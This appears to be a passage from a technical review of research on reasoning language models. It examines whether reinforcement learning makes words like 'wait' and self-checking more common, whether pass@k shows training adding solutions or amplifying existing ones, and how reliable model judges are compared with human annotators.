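These are good examples of verification, and copied reasoning traces are a less likely source here than in most other models. But a weak checkpoint also writes "Wait" in another sample. It gives 704 as the sum of 40, 152 and 549, then redoes the sum with 512, which it had found earlier, in place of 549. The new sum is 704, so the arithmetic is now right, but the correct answer to the problem is 240. A weak model could therefore already write "Wait" and make a small check, though selected traces can't show how common either was before reinforcement learning.

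### Tracing one word through training

Kou and colleagues counted how many times 120 models wrote "wait" per 1,000 tokens, mostly on 500 MATH problems. They consider the word near-absent if a model writes it less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, or less than once in 20,000.

Their main comparison covers 18 zero-RL runs that started from nine base models without the word. These base models belong to the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The team did some of the runs itself and used models released by other groups for the rest. It included a released model only if it could reproduce at least half of the model's published accuracy and the length limit cut off fewer than a fifth of the model's answers.

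Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across the 18 runs, but in 17 of them the word stayed below the threshold. Models trained from Qwen2.5-32B show the contrast most clearly, because they share a base model:

| Model trained from Qwen2.5-32B | Training | MATH accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 91.4% | Below 0.01 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Zero-RL | 76.4% | Below 0.01 |
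| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | Cold start, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |

DAPO is not one of the 18 because its developers published no accuracy on these problems for comparison. Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens, yet it solved at least as many of the problems as the models that write it very often.

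The same pattern holds for 13 of 14 models that were fine-tuned on reasoning traces and whose base models did not write the word. Each of the 13 writes it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, often starts sentences with "but" or "perhaps" instead. Kou and colleagues take this as evidence that a model copies whichever markers its training traces contain.

The accuracy gains partly reflect the prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 16.9% before training and 76.0% afterwards in the team's run, but Liu and colleagues measured 69.0% for the same base model when they gave it only the question. Much of the apparent gain may come from learning to deal with a particular prompt. This doesn't affect the count of "wait", but it makes the median gain of 42.9 points a poor measure of how much mathematical ability the models gained without "wait".

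### A missing word and a missing behaviour

A model can check its work without writing "wait", and Mistral-Small-24B seems to do so. Using a judge, Zeng and colleagues found much more verification and backtracking in its answers after zero-RL than before. In the released model from that training, Kou and colleagues found only seven matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens. The few genuine uses came after the final answer, and the rest were in garbled text. The two teams used different problems, and the judge may have made mistakes, but the most likely explanation is that the model learned to check its work using other words.

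Kou and colleagues also looked for other openings, such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check". These did not replace "wait" in their own runs on Qwen2.5-Math. Nearly all the matches were "however", which can introduce a correction or just a contrast.

Two findings on Qwen2.5 can both be right. Liu and colleagues found reflective phrases in its base models using a list that didn't include "wait", and Kou and colleagues found that the same family almost never writes "wait". Only the first finding is about reflective behaviour, since the second concerns a single word.

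General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, is the exception among the 18 runs. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, over a hundred times as often. Most uses opened a self-correction, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The trained model's rate varied from 0.14 to 0.37 with the sampling settings but stayed above the threshold. The same method applied to Qwen3-14B-Base produced a rate of only 0.04.

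Kou and colleagues suggest that the word "wait" was latent in the smaller model, because one stage of Qwen3's pretraining used more scientific, programming and synthetic text. It is unclear whether that text included reasoning traces. In the team's own run, with a different setup, the same base model wrote "wait" about 0.02 times per 1,000 tokens, so its rate before reinforcement learning was not zero and depended on the conditions. During that run, the rate rose to 0.08 and then fell to 0.03.

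The other base models may also have had rates above zero. Qwen2.5-32B wrote no "wait" in 424,454 tokens with Open-Reasoner-Zero's prompt, but its true rate could still be about 0.007 per 1,000 tokens. At that rate, a training run that generated a billion tokens would contain about 7,000 instances. These models may therefore have produced examples of "wait" during training that reinforcement learning did not amplify, presumably because answers containing the word were not correct more often.

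### What happened to the word in OLMo-3

For OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo-2, the Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues could therefore follow "wait" through the whole history of the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Stage | MATH accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
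| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| After zero-RL | 84.9% | 12.68 |

The rate rose about a hundredfold during mid-training, when the developers added reasoning traces to the data. This doesn't prove that the traces caused the rise, because mid-training changed other parts of the data too. The model also solved almost no problems before mid-training, so its earlier output contained few solutions to check.

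The word can become more common without an equal increase in reflection. Annotators examined 27 uses from each stage and judged 2 of the pretraining uses and 15 of the mid-training uses to be reflective. Kou and colleagues had decided to describe the mid-training uses as reflective only if the share reached 75%. It was 56%, so they report only the counts.

Zero-RL more than doubled the rate at which the model wrote "wait" and changed how it used the word. The share of instances written exactly as "Wait," with a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, sentences that opened with it became about half as long, and repetitions such as "Wait, wait" became more common. On one problem, three checkpoints used the word 10, 16 and 36 times in answers of roughly similar length. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", while the last checkpoint wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already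 correct.

The size of the increase depends on how the researchers sample the model's answers. When sampling was less random, the final model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29.1% of its answers hit the length limit. On a set of science questions with five worked examples in the prompt, it wrote the word only 0.22 times per 1,000 tokens.

It also depends on the training method, so a base model that already uses the word may not use it more often after reinforcement learning. Another released zero-RL run, on MiMo-7B, raised the rate from 4.95 to 6.62. But when Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, without a penalty for drift, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value. In the Allen Institute's run, it had risen to 1.58 times the starting value by step 400.

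### Adding "wait" and training it away

Kou and colleagues then tested their prediction that reinforcement learning would make "wait" more common in a model already trained to write it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which almost never writes "wait", on 512 correct traces in which sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, but the word did not appear in about 3.1 million tokens.

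Shorter answers could have explained the drop in the rate. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit the 3,072-token limit and earned no reward, which favoured shorter answers, and the average length fell from 2,466 to 767 tokens. The team therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The rate among finished answers still fell from 7.45 to less than 0.01.

The researchers conclude that the training penalised the word "wait" itself. The control makes length a weaker explanation, but 23.3% of the fine-tuned model's answers still hit the higher limit, so some pressure towards shorter answers remained. In a parallel run, the researchers replaced "Wait," with "Next," in the example traces, and about 12% of the "Next," instances survived training. Even a neutral added opening therefore tends to disappear, though "wait" disappeared far more completely.

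In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent after a model had learned them from examples. Those examples contained actual checks and changes of approach, whereas Kou and colleagues could replace "Wait," with "Next," in their traces and leave the rest of the solution unchanged. "Wait," may have done nothing for the answer, so it is not surprising that GRPO dropped it. This result shows that GRPO doesn't preserve every reflective-sounding habit, but not what would happen to useful checks in the same model.

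### Whether "wait" signals an error

The change in OLMo-3 could mean that the model got better at noticing errors, or just that it wrote "wait" more freely. To distinguish these explanations, Kou and colleagues gave each checkpoint the beginning of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error. They recorded whether a revision marker appeared in the next two sentences.

The hit rate is the share of solutions with an error that a marker follows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones that a marker follows. Two measures from signal detection theory combine them:

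d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the marker separates errors from correct steps better. A lower c means the model writes the marker more often in both cases.

For "wait" alone, the results before and after zero-RL were:

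| Measure | OLMo-3 base model | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

For the base model, z(0.471) is about −0.07 and z(0.199) is about −0.85, so d′ ≈ 0.77. The hit rate rose much more than the false-alarm rate, so the model became better at marking errors, but it also wrote the word more readily. With all revision markers counted, d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and c fell from 0.11 to −0.24.

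They had predicted that d′ would fall, based on the idea from historical linguistics that frequent words often lose some of their meaning. They expected "wait" to lose its connection with errors as it became more common. The increase in d′ is some of the better evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a behaviour the base model already has, since merely using "wait" more often would have raised both rates without improving d′.

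A single "wait" is still weak evidence of a mistake if mistakes are rare. Suppose one step in twenty contains an error. At the rates after training, about 3.7% of all steps would be errors followed by "wait" and 24.1% would be correct steps followed by "wait", so only about 13% of the instances of "wait" would follow an error. For the base model, the figure would be 11%.

The pattern also doesn't hold for all reinforcement learning. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model already trained on reasoning traces, d′ for all markers fell from 0.97 to 0.86 and c rose slightly. And the test uses planted arithmetic errors, which may be easier for a model to notice than its own wrong assumptions or flawed plans.

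### A judge that reversed the trend

Kou and colleagues also compared two language-model judges with people. A panel of ten annotators with doctoral-level training discussed 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base model and a late zero-RL checkpoint, and agreed on which ones revised earlier work. After weighting the sample to represent all sentences, the shares were:

| Who labelled the sentences | Base model | Late checkpoint |
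|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

According to the human labels, revisions became much more common. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct labelled so many ordinary base-model sentences as revisions that its figures show a decline instead. Its agreement with the panel on individual sentences was moderate, with a kappa of 0.64 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). The other judge's kappa was only slightly higher, at 0.71, but its labels correctly showed an increase.

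A judge that agrees fairly well with human labels on average can still get the trend wrong. If it makes the same kinds of errors at the same rates throughout training, the trend it shows can still be in the right direction. But if its errors depend on the style of the text, and training changes that style, the trend can be an artefact. A study that reports a change in behaviour therefore needs human labels from both the beginning and the end of training.

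Gandhi et al. and Zeng et al. used judges that the comparison didn't include, so it doesn't show that their counts are wrong. The kind of error that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made would have inflated the starting figure for Mistral-Small-24B and hidden the rise that Zeng et al. reported. Too many false positives after training could still have exaggerated that rise. Essential AI compared its judge, DeepSeek-V3, with human labels on three datasets. At least 95% of the reflections the judge flagged were real, but it missed between 24% and 39% of the real ones.

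The human comparison is small, and the 95% interval for the panel's 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. The annotators settled on labels through discussion, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently.

Judge errors also affected another of Kou and colleagues' experiments, in which they inserted either "Wait," or "Next," after correct steps. Their main judge, again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, counted more revisions after "Wait,", and the difference grew from 6.7 to 15.3 percentage points during zero-RL. But in a check of 40 continuations, it recognised only 26.8% of those that the human panel considered revisions. An automatic measure that looked for changed values also failed its own check, so the team treats the experiment as inconclusive.

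### Larger models without a baseline

Kou and colleagues' comparison is observational, except for their own training runs. The released models differ in data, training method and prompts, and each released series of checkpoints comes from a single run. The reinforcement learning in the study covers only English mathematics and models with at most 32 billion parameters. Within that range, there is strong evidence that zero-RL rarely makes "wait" common in a model that almost never wrote it before. The evidence on whether zero-RL can make checking common is much weaker, and the results for Mistral-Small-24B suggest that it sometimes can.

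Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model is about thirty times larger than the largest in this comparison, and they don't report how often it wrote "wait" before reinforcement learning. Counting the word in a few thousand answers from Ling-2.5-1T-Base, with the prompt used at the start of training, would give a baseline. Having people label self-checking in a sample of answers from before and after training would give a baseline for the checking itself.

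## Whether training adds solutions or makes existing ones more frequent

Sampling a base model many times can also show which problems it is able to solve. If it solves a problem in even a few of a thousand attempts, reinforcement learning may only have made that solution more frequent. If the base model fails every time and the trained model succeeds, there is stronger evidence that training added the solution. Researchers have used this test to argue for both conclusions.

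### Counting the problems a model can solve

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups and 56 contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 ≈ 53%. This estimator is unbiased, while the simpler 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 49% here and is too low on average.

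If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A success rate of 2% per attempt gives a pass@256 of about 99%. If training raises the rate to 60%, single-attempt accuracy rises by 58 points, but pass@256 hardly changes. At large k, pass@k mostly measures whether a solution appears at all.

Which of two models scores higher can therefore depend on k. Suppose that, on a set of 100 problems, a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems, a trained model has a 60% chance on each of 70, and neither ever solves the rest. On a single attempt per problem, the trained model solves 42% of the set on average and the base model 4%. The base model overtakes it at k = 41 and approaches 80% as k grows, while the trained model stays at about 70%.

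### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with zero-RL models trained from them, most of which Zeng and colleagues had released. They used six tests, from grade-school problems to AIME 2024, and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples.

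The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with images, although there the training had mostly started from instruction-tuned models.

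The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Of about 50 programming problems with listed results, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes correct solutions more frequent without producing new reasoning patterns, and that it often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. They contrast this with distillation (fine-tuning on another model's traces). A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every k they tested.

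In a run of their own, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training step | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

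By the end, the model solved about 42 fewer test problems within 256 attempts than it had before training. But at 128 problems per step, it had gone through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. After step 150, its single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems and by only 3 points on the test problems. Some of the drop in problems solved may therefore come from training repeatedly on a small set of problems.

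The evidence for narrowing is also weaker in the team's comparison of six algorithms. On the same test problems, the models trained with three of the algorithms had a pass@256 of 69.2% to 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model. On 500 MATH problems, all six trained models slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256. These results are better evidence that training added little coverage than that it reduced coverage.

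When a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model at large k, its less varied answers explain part of the gap. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. The trained model then solved slightly more problems at large k than before, but still fewer than the base model.

They also used perplexity to test whether the base model could have written the trained model's answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens in a text. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, comparable to that of the answers the base model was most likely to write.

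The sample is tiny. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so a trace can have low perplexity even if it contains a few steps that the base model would almost never take. Suppose a trace of 1,000 tokens contains one decisive token, such as the first word of a change of approach, to which the base model gives a probability of 0.001. That token raises the perplexity of the whole trace by less than 1%.

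### When the right answer is a guess

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average, so with 1,024 attempts per problem it would get about 64% of the problems right at least once. Language models don't guess this evenly, but a model that gives more varied answers will get more problems right by luck, and pass@k counts those problems as solved.

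Yue and colleagues took two precautions against this. First, they removed AIME problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model occasionally got right without writing any reasoning. This left 18 of the 30 problems, and the curves kept their general shape. Second, they read the traces behind correct answers to the hardest of these problems, which the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved seven of them. The team could judge six of those seven, and five had at least one sound trace. The trained model had solved six, four of them with a sound trace.

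*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoT-Pass@K. It uses the Pass@K formula but replaces c, the number of correct answers, with the number of answers in which both the result and the reasoning are correct. Wen, Liu and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, the zero-RL model trained from it. There were too many traces for people to read, so an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each one several times.

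The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k. When attempts counted only if their reasoning was sound, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which are newer than the base model's training data. It was much smaller on MATH and on another set of contest problems, which the base model could solve with sound reasoning given enough attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

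The two teams' checks differ partly because "correct reasoning" can be judged more or less strictly. Yue and colleagues print a base-model trace as an example of a correct chain of thought. The problem gives the numbers of residents of a town who own each of four things, and asks how many own all four. The ownership totals add up to 2,024, but the model writes 1,924. It should then subtract 437 + 2 × 234 = 905, but subtracts 805. The errors cancel, so the model reaches the right answer, 73. These researchers accepted the trace, whose method is sound, but a strict judge would reject it for its arithmetic errors.

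This makes me cautious about the size of the gap that Wen and colleagues found, though probably not about its direction.

The judge is a reasoning model, and Kou and colleagues showed that a judge's error rate can change with the style of the text. Wen and colleagues call their reliance on a model judge a key limitation. They also offer a more modest interpretation of their result, which is that the trained model writes more traces in which this particular judge finds no error.

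They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Their theorem assumes that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 20% of the traces are sound, and that sound traces reach the correct answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26, and under GRPO a sound trace has an expected advantage of about +1.46 and a flawed one about −0.36. Training therefore makes sound traces more common.

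However, this result concerns how often sound traces appear. The effect requires some of the initial samples to have sound traces already, so it fits the view that training amplifies what the base model can already do. It also fades once nearly every answer is correct. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, most of the training questions they tracked reached that point after 400 steps. For these questions, the median share of correct answers with sound traces was still only about 0.7.

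### Programming problems and longer training

Guessing matters much less in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests, but the results still conflict. Yue and colleagues found that the starting model overtook the trained one on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, even for DeepCoder-14B, which started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Wen and colleagues tested AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which also started from a distilled model, on six versions of the same benchmark and found that it stayed ahead of its starting model on most of them at up to 1,024 attempts.

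The models differ in size and training recipe, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The AceReason result is evidence against a general rule that reinforcement learning cannot extend the range of problems a model solves. It is weaker evidence about zero-RL, because the starting model had already learned from another model's reasoning.

Another objection is that most runs are too short and too narrow. Mingjie Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. Their 2025 project, ProRL, trained for longer and on more varied tasks. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team reported new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged a loss of capacity as measured by pass@k. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run doesn't answer the objection, since it repeated the same 2,000 mathematics problems.

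*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for curriculum training, which changes the problems in stages. Zhang, Neubig and Yue provide better-controlled evidence that the choice of problems matters. The pass@128 of their tiny models rose after training on problems that the base model could only sometimes solve.

### Matching the trained model without training

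*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), by Karan and Du, changes how answers are sampled from the base model without changing its weights. The method aims to sample from a "power distribution", which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1. A power above 1 makes likely answers even more likely.

Sharpening the probabilities of complete answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each next-token choice separately. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A there are three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a 20% probability. After B there is only one, with a 40% probability. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers gives the B answer a share of 57%. Squaring only the next-token probabilities gives A a share of 69%, because that calculation ignores how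 the answer continues.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a change to a sample and accepts it with a probability based on how likely the new version is relative to the old one. Without any training or external signal, they report single-attempt accuracy about the same as that of a state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithm, and sometimes better.

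This is good evidence for the amplification view. The method uses no information about which answers are correct, so its gains must come from the base model's own probabilities. It also helps explain why random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math, since they too reinforced what the model was already likely to do. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that reinforcement learning works the same way, and the method needs extra computation when answering to achieve its gains. It is also unlikely to help where the base model assigns a wrong solution a much higher probability than a correct one.

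### Ring-Zero's "discovery" and "sharpening"

Tang and colleagues propose that both views are right at different times. During the early training of Ring-Zero, pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They call the first phase "discovery", in which the model finds reasoning patterns that were dormant after pretraining, and the second "sharpening", in which it uses them more consistently.

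The levelling off fits Yue and colleagues' account of what training does, but the initial rise does not. The rise could come from new solutions or from better formatting, since early in zero-RL a model also learns to finish its answers in the required format. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a newer base model, notes that base models often make formatting errors and that their results vary a lot between samples, which is why the model's developers use pass@k with many samples. If some of Ring-Zero's early answers had sound reasoning but an unreadable ending, learning the format would raise pass@1024 without any new solution. Tang and colleagues plot the rise but don't separate the two explanations.

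Even a rise in correct, well-formatted solutions would not prove that they were new. If training makes a solution appear in one attempt in 100 instead of one in 10,000, its pass@1024 rises from about 10% to almost 100%, even though the model could already produce it. Tang and colleagues also describe the knowledge from pretraining as a "rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can achieve, which is closer to amplification than the word "discovery" suggests.

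### Rare checks and dependable ones

The base-model trace about the town's residents also shows what a rare self-check can look like. Yue and colleagues selected it by hand from 2,048 attempts at hard AIME problems. The model first gets a negative number of residents who own all four things, writes "there is an error in our calculations" and starts again. It then gets 900 = 1924, rejects that too and tries another approach. The first attempt used the correct equation and went wrong only in the arithmetic. Neither check found the cause of the failure, but they kept the model from giving an impossible answer.

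Such examples, and the reflective phrases that researchers counted in other base models, make it hard to argue that self-checking first appears during reinforcement learning. They don't show that the base model checks itself reliably, and neither does pass@k, which measures only whether answers are correct, not how the model reached them.

For long solutions, making an existing behaviour more reliable can have nearly the same effect as adding a new ability. Suppose a solution contains three mistakes, and a base model has a 5% chance of noticing and repairing each one. It repairs all three about once in 8,000 attempts, which gives a pass@1024 of 12%. If training raises the chance of each repair to 80%, the model succeeds in 51% of attempts, even though training has only made an existing behaviour more frequent.

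Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among the k samples. A researcher with the reference answer can do this, but a user with 256 different solutions often can't. Taking a vote fails if the right answer appears in 2% of them and one wrong answer appears in 30%. A model that reliably detects an impossible result, such as a negative number of residents, can discard some wrong answers itself, but this barely raises its pass@256.

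## Whether written checks and changes of course improve answers

A check raises accuracy only if it makes the model more likely to replace a wrong answer than a right one. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability p, and its check flags wrong answers at rate h and right answers at rate f. If the check flags the answer, the model discards it and tries once more, again with probability p of being right. Otherwise it keeps the answer.

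The model gains when it flags a wrong answer and the retry is right, which has probability (1 − p)hp. It loses when it flags a right answer and the retry is wrong, which has probability pf(1 − p). The change in accuracy is therefore

p(1 − p)(h − f)

If retries succeed at the same rate p as first attempts, checking raises accuracy whenever the model flags a larger share of its wrong answers (h) than of its right ones (f), so even a poor check can help. For example, with p = 0.6, h = 0.7 and f = 0.2, a model facing 100 problems gets 60 right at first and needlessly flags 12 of those. It gets 40 wrong and flags 28. Of the 40 retries, 24 succeed, so the final score is 48 + 24 = 72, a gain of 12 points.

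A model that flags every answer gains nothing, because each replacement is, on average, as likely to be correct as the original. The gain is also small on problems that are very easy or very hard for the model, because p(1 − p) is small there. The check in the example would add 12.5 points at p = 0.5 but only 2.4 at p = 0.95. If OLMo-3 flagged wrong and correct answers at the rates it wrote "wait" after planted errors and correct steps, respectively, the gain at p = 0.6 would be about 6.5 points before zero-RL and 11.6 points after it.

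### Why a retry often repeats the mistake

The formula treats all problems as equally hard and each retry as independent of the first attempt. In practice, a model that fails a problem once is more likely than average to fail it again. Suppose the model always solves half the problems and solves the other half 20% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 60%, but the same check now adds only 4 points, because all the errors are on the harder problems, where a retry succeeds only 20% of the time.

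Within a single trace, the retry also follows the text of the failed attempt. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of that text with rebus puzzles, in which letters, pictures and positions encode a word or phrase. For example, the letters M and A inside a large E stand for "Maine". The test used traces in which a model had noticed a conflict in its reasoning while it favoured a wrong answer. The model then continued from either its earlier reasoning or only the puzzle and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict.

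| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the wrong answer | Reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Kept | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Removed | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Kept | 47.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Removed | 9.1% | 15.9% |

Without the earlier text, the models dropped their wrong answers much more often, but they usually switched to another wrong answer. The experiment covers only 60 cases for the first model and 44 for the second. Removing the text also led to more errors in control cases where the model had been right.

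Some mistakes come from an early misreading that more reasoning will not fix. When Guo and colleagues gave three models written descriptions of the pictures in 100 puzzles, the models' accuracy rose by 10 to 16 percentage points.

### Step-by-step checks in small transformers

In a long solution, a check can catch a mistake before later steps build on it. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyses a solution with n steps, each of which the model gets right with probability μ. Without checks, the whole solution is correct with probability μⁿ. When a check rejects a step, the model retries that step until an attempt passes.

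They proved that, with unlimited attempts, checking raises accuracy exactly when the rate of accepting wrong steps and the rate of rejecting right steps add up to less than 1. This is the condition h > f again, since the first rate is 1 − h and the second is f. While the solution is still on track, the probability that an accepted step is right is

μ(1 − f) / [μ(1 − f) + (1 − μ)(1 − h)]

If 90% of first attempts at a step are right (μ = 0.9), and the check again catches 70% of wrong steps (h = 0.7) and rejects 20% of right ones (f = 0.2), then 0.72/0.75 = 96% of accepted steps are right. The chance of getting ten steps in a row right rises from 35% to 66%, and the model needs about 13 attempts on average instead of 10.

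The theorem also assumes that rejecting one attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success. Yu and colleagues extended the analysis to cases where a rejection is a sign that the problem is unfamiliar to the model, so later attempts succeed less often. The limit on false alarms is stricter in these cases.

They also analysed backtracking after a fixed number of rejected attempts at a step. On long problems, this works better than simple retries if the model is allowed enough attempts per step and rejects steps more often after an earlier mistake than without one. Backtracking should suit Sudoku, because a wrong entry often leads to a visible clash in a row, column or block. In long multiplication, a wrong partial sum looks like any other number, and the model can detect it only by redoing the earlier steps.

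To test this, the team trained transformers with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters on multiplication and Sudoku, without natural language. A program labelled sampled steps as right or wrong, and the models learned to predict the labels. The team could then run the same model on the same problems with its checks switched on or off. This removes the main difficulty in studying reflection, which is that models tend to reflect more on problems they find hard.

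Checking with simple retries raised accuracy on the harder problems for the two larger model sizes. It greatly reduced accuracy for one of the smallest multiplication models, which rejected too many correct steps. Backtracking beat simple retries in Sudoku but not in multiplication, as the analysis predicts.

Learning to check also made some models better at the steps themselves. In multiplication, the 1- and 4-million-parameter models became much more accurate after learning to give each step a single right-or-wrong label, even with checking turned off during the test. The researchers suggest that learning to judge steps improves the network's internal representations. This training stage also repeated the worked solutions, so extra practice may have contributed, but it probably doesn't explain all the gains, because they depended on the kind of check as well as the size of the model.

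Yu and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO and a reward for correct final answers. Accuracy rose on hard multiplication problems of the sizes used in training, but hardly changed on longer numbers. The models became more lenient, rejecting fewer right steps but accepting more wrong ones, so both f and h fell. Greater leniency does not by itself mean that the models got better at telling right steps from wrong ones.

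A limit on attempts during training could produce this shift, because each false alarm uses up an attempt. By contrast, zero-RL made OLMo-3 more likely to write "wait" and better at using it to mark errors. A reward for correct answers can therefore improve a model's checks or just change how readily the model flags errors.

When the small models could choose whether to check a step, GRPO training with a sampling temperature of 1.25 made checks much more common. At a temperature of 1, checks stayed rare. The team concludes that training favours checking when the model's attempts vary enough for a retry to find something better.

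### Why answers with reflection look worse

Researchers can't cleanly switch off a large model's checks, so many compare answers that contain reflection with answers that don't. Liu and colleagues did this for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and found that its answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

The reflection may still have been useful. The difficulty of the problems can distort the comparison, as it does for long and short answers. Even if all the problems were equally hard, a useful check would give a similar result, because it flags answers that are already wrong and retrying doesn't correct all of them. In the example with 100 problems, the model flags 40 answers, and 24 of them (60%) are right after retries. Of the 60 it leaves alone, 48 (80%) are right. The flagged answers are 20 points less accurate, although the check raised overall accuracy by 12 points.

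The largest study of this kind is *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* by d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026). They used GRPO to train instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. They also trained the smallest model separately on cryptic crossword clues and on Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free a car.

The researchers tested checkpoints every 50 steps at four sampling temperatures, with eight answers per problem, and collected more than a million traces. They counted a "shift" when a trace contained a phrase such as "wait" or "hold on" and GPT-4o judged that the model had materially revised its approach. GPT-4o agreed well with the majority of human annotators (a kappa of 0.79), but this comparison used only 20 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed much less (0.42).

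Shifts appeared in 6.3% of all traces and did not become more frequent with training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate was 1.2% on crosswords, 2.6% on mathematics and 14.3% on Rush Hour. Across these tasks, 2.6% of answers with a shift were right, compared with 16.4% of those without one.

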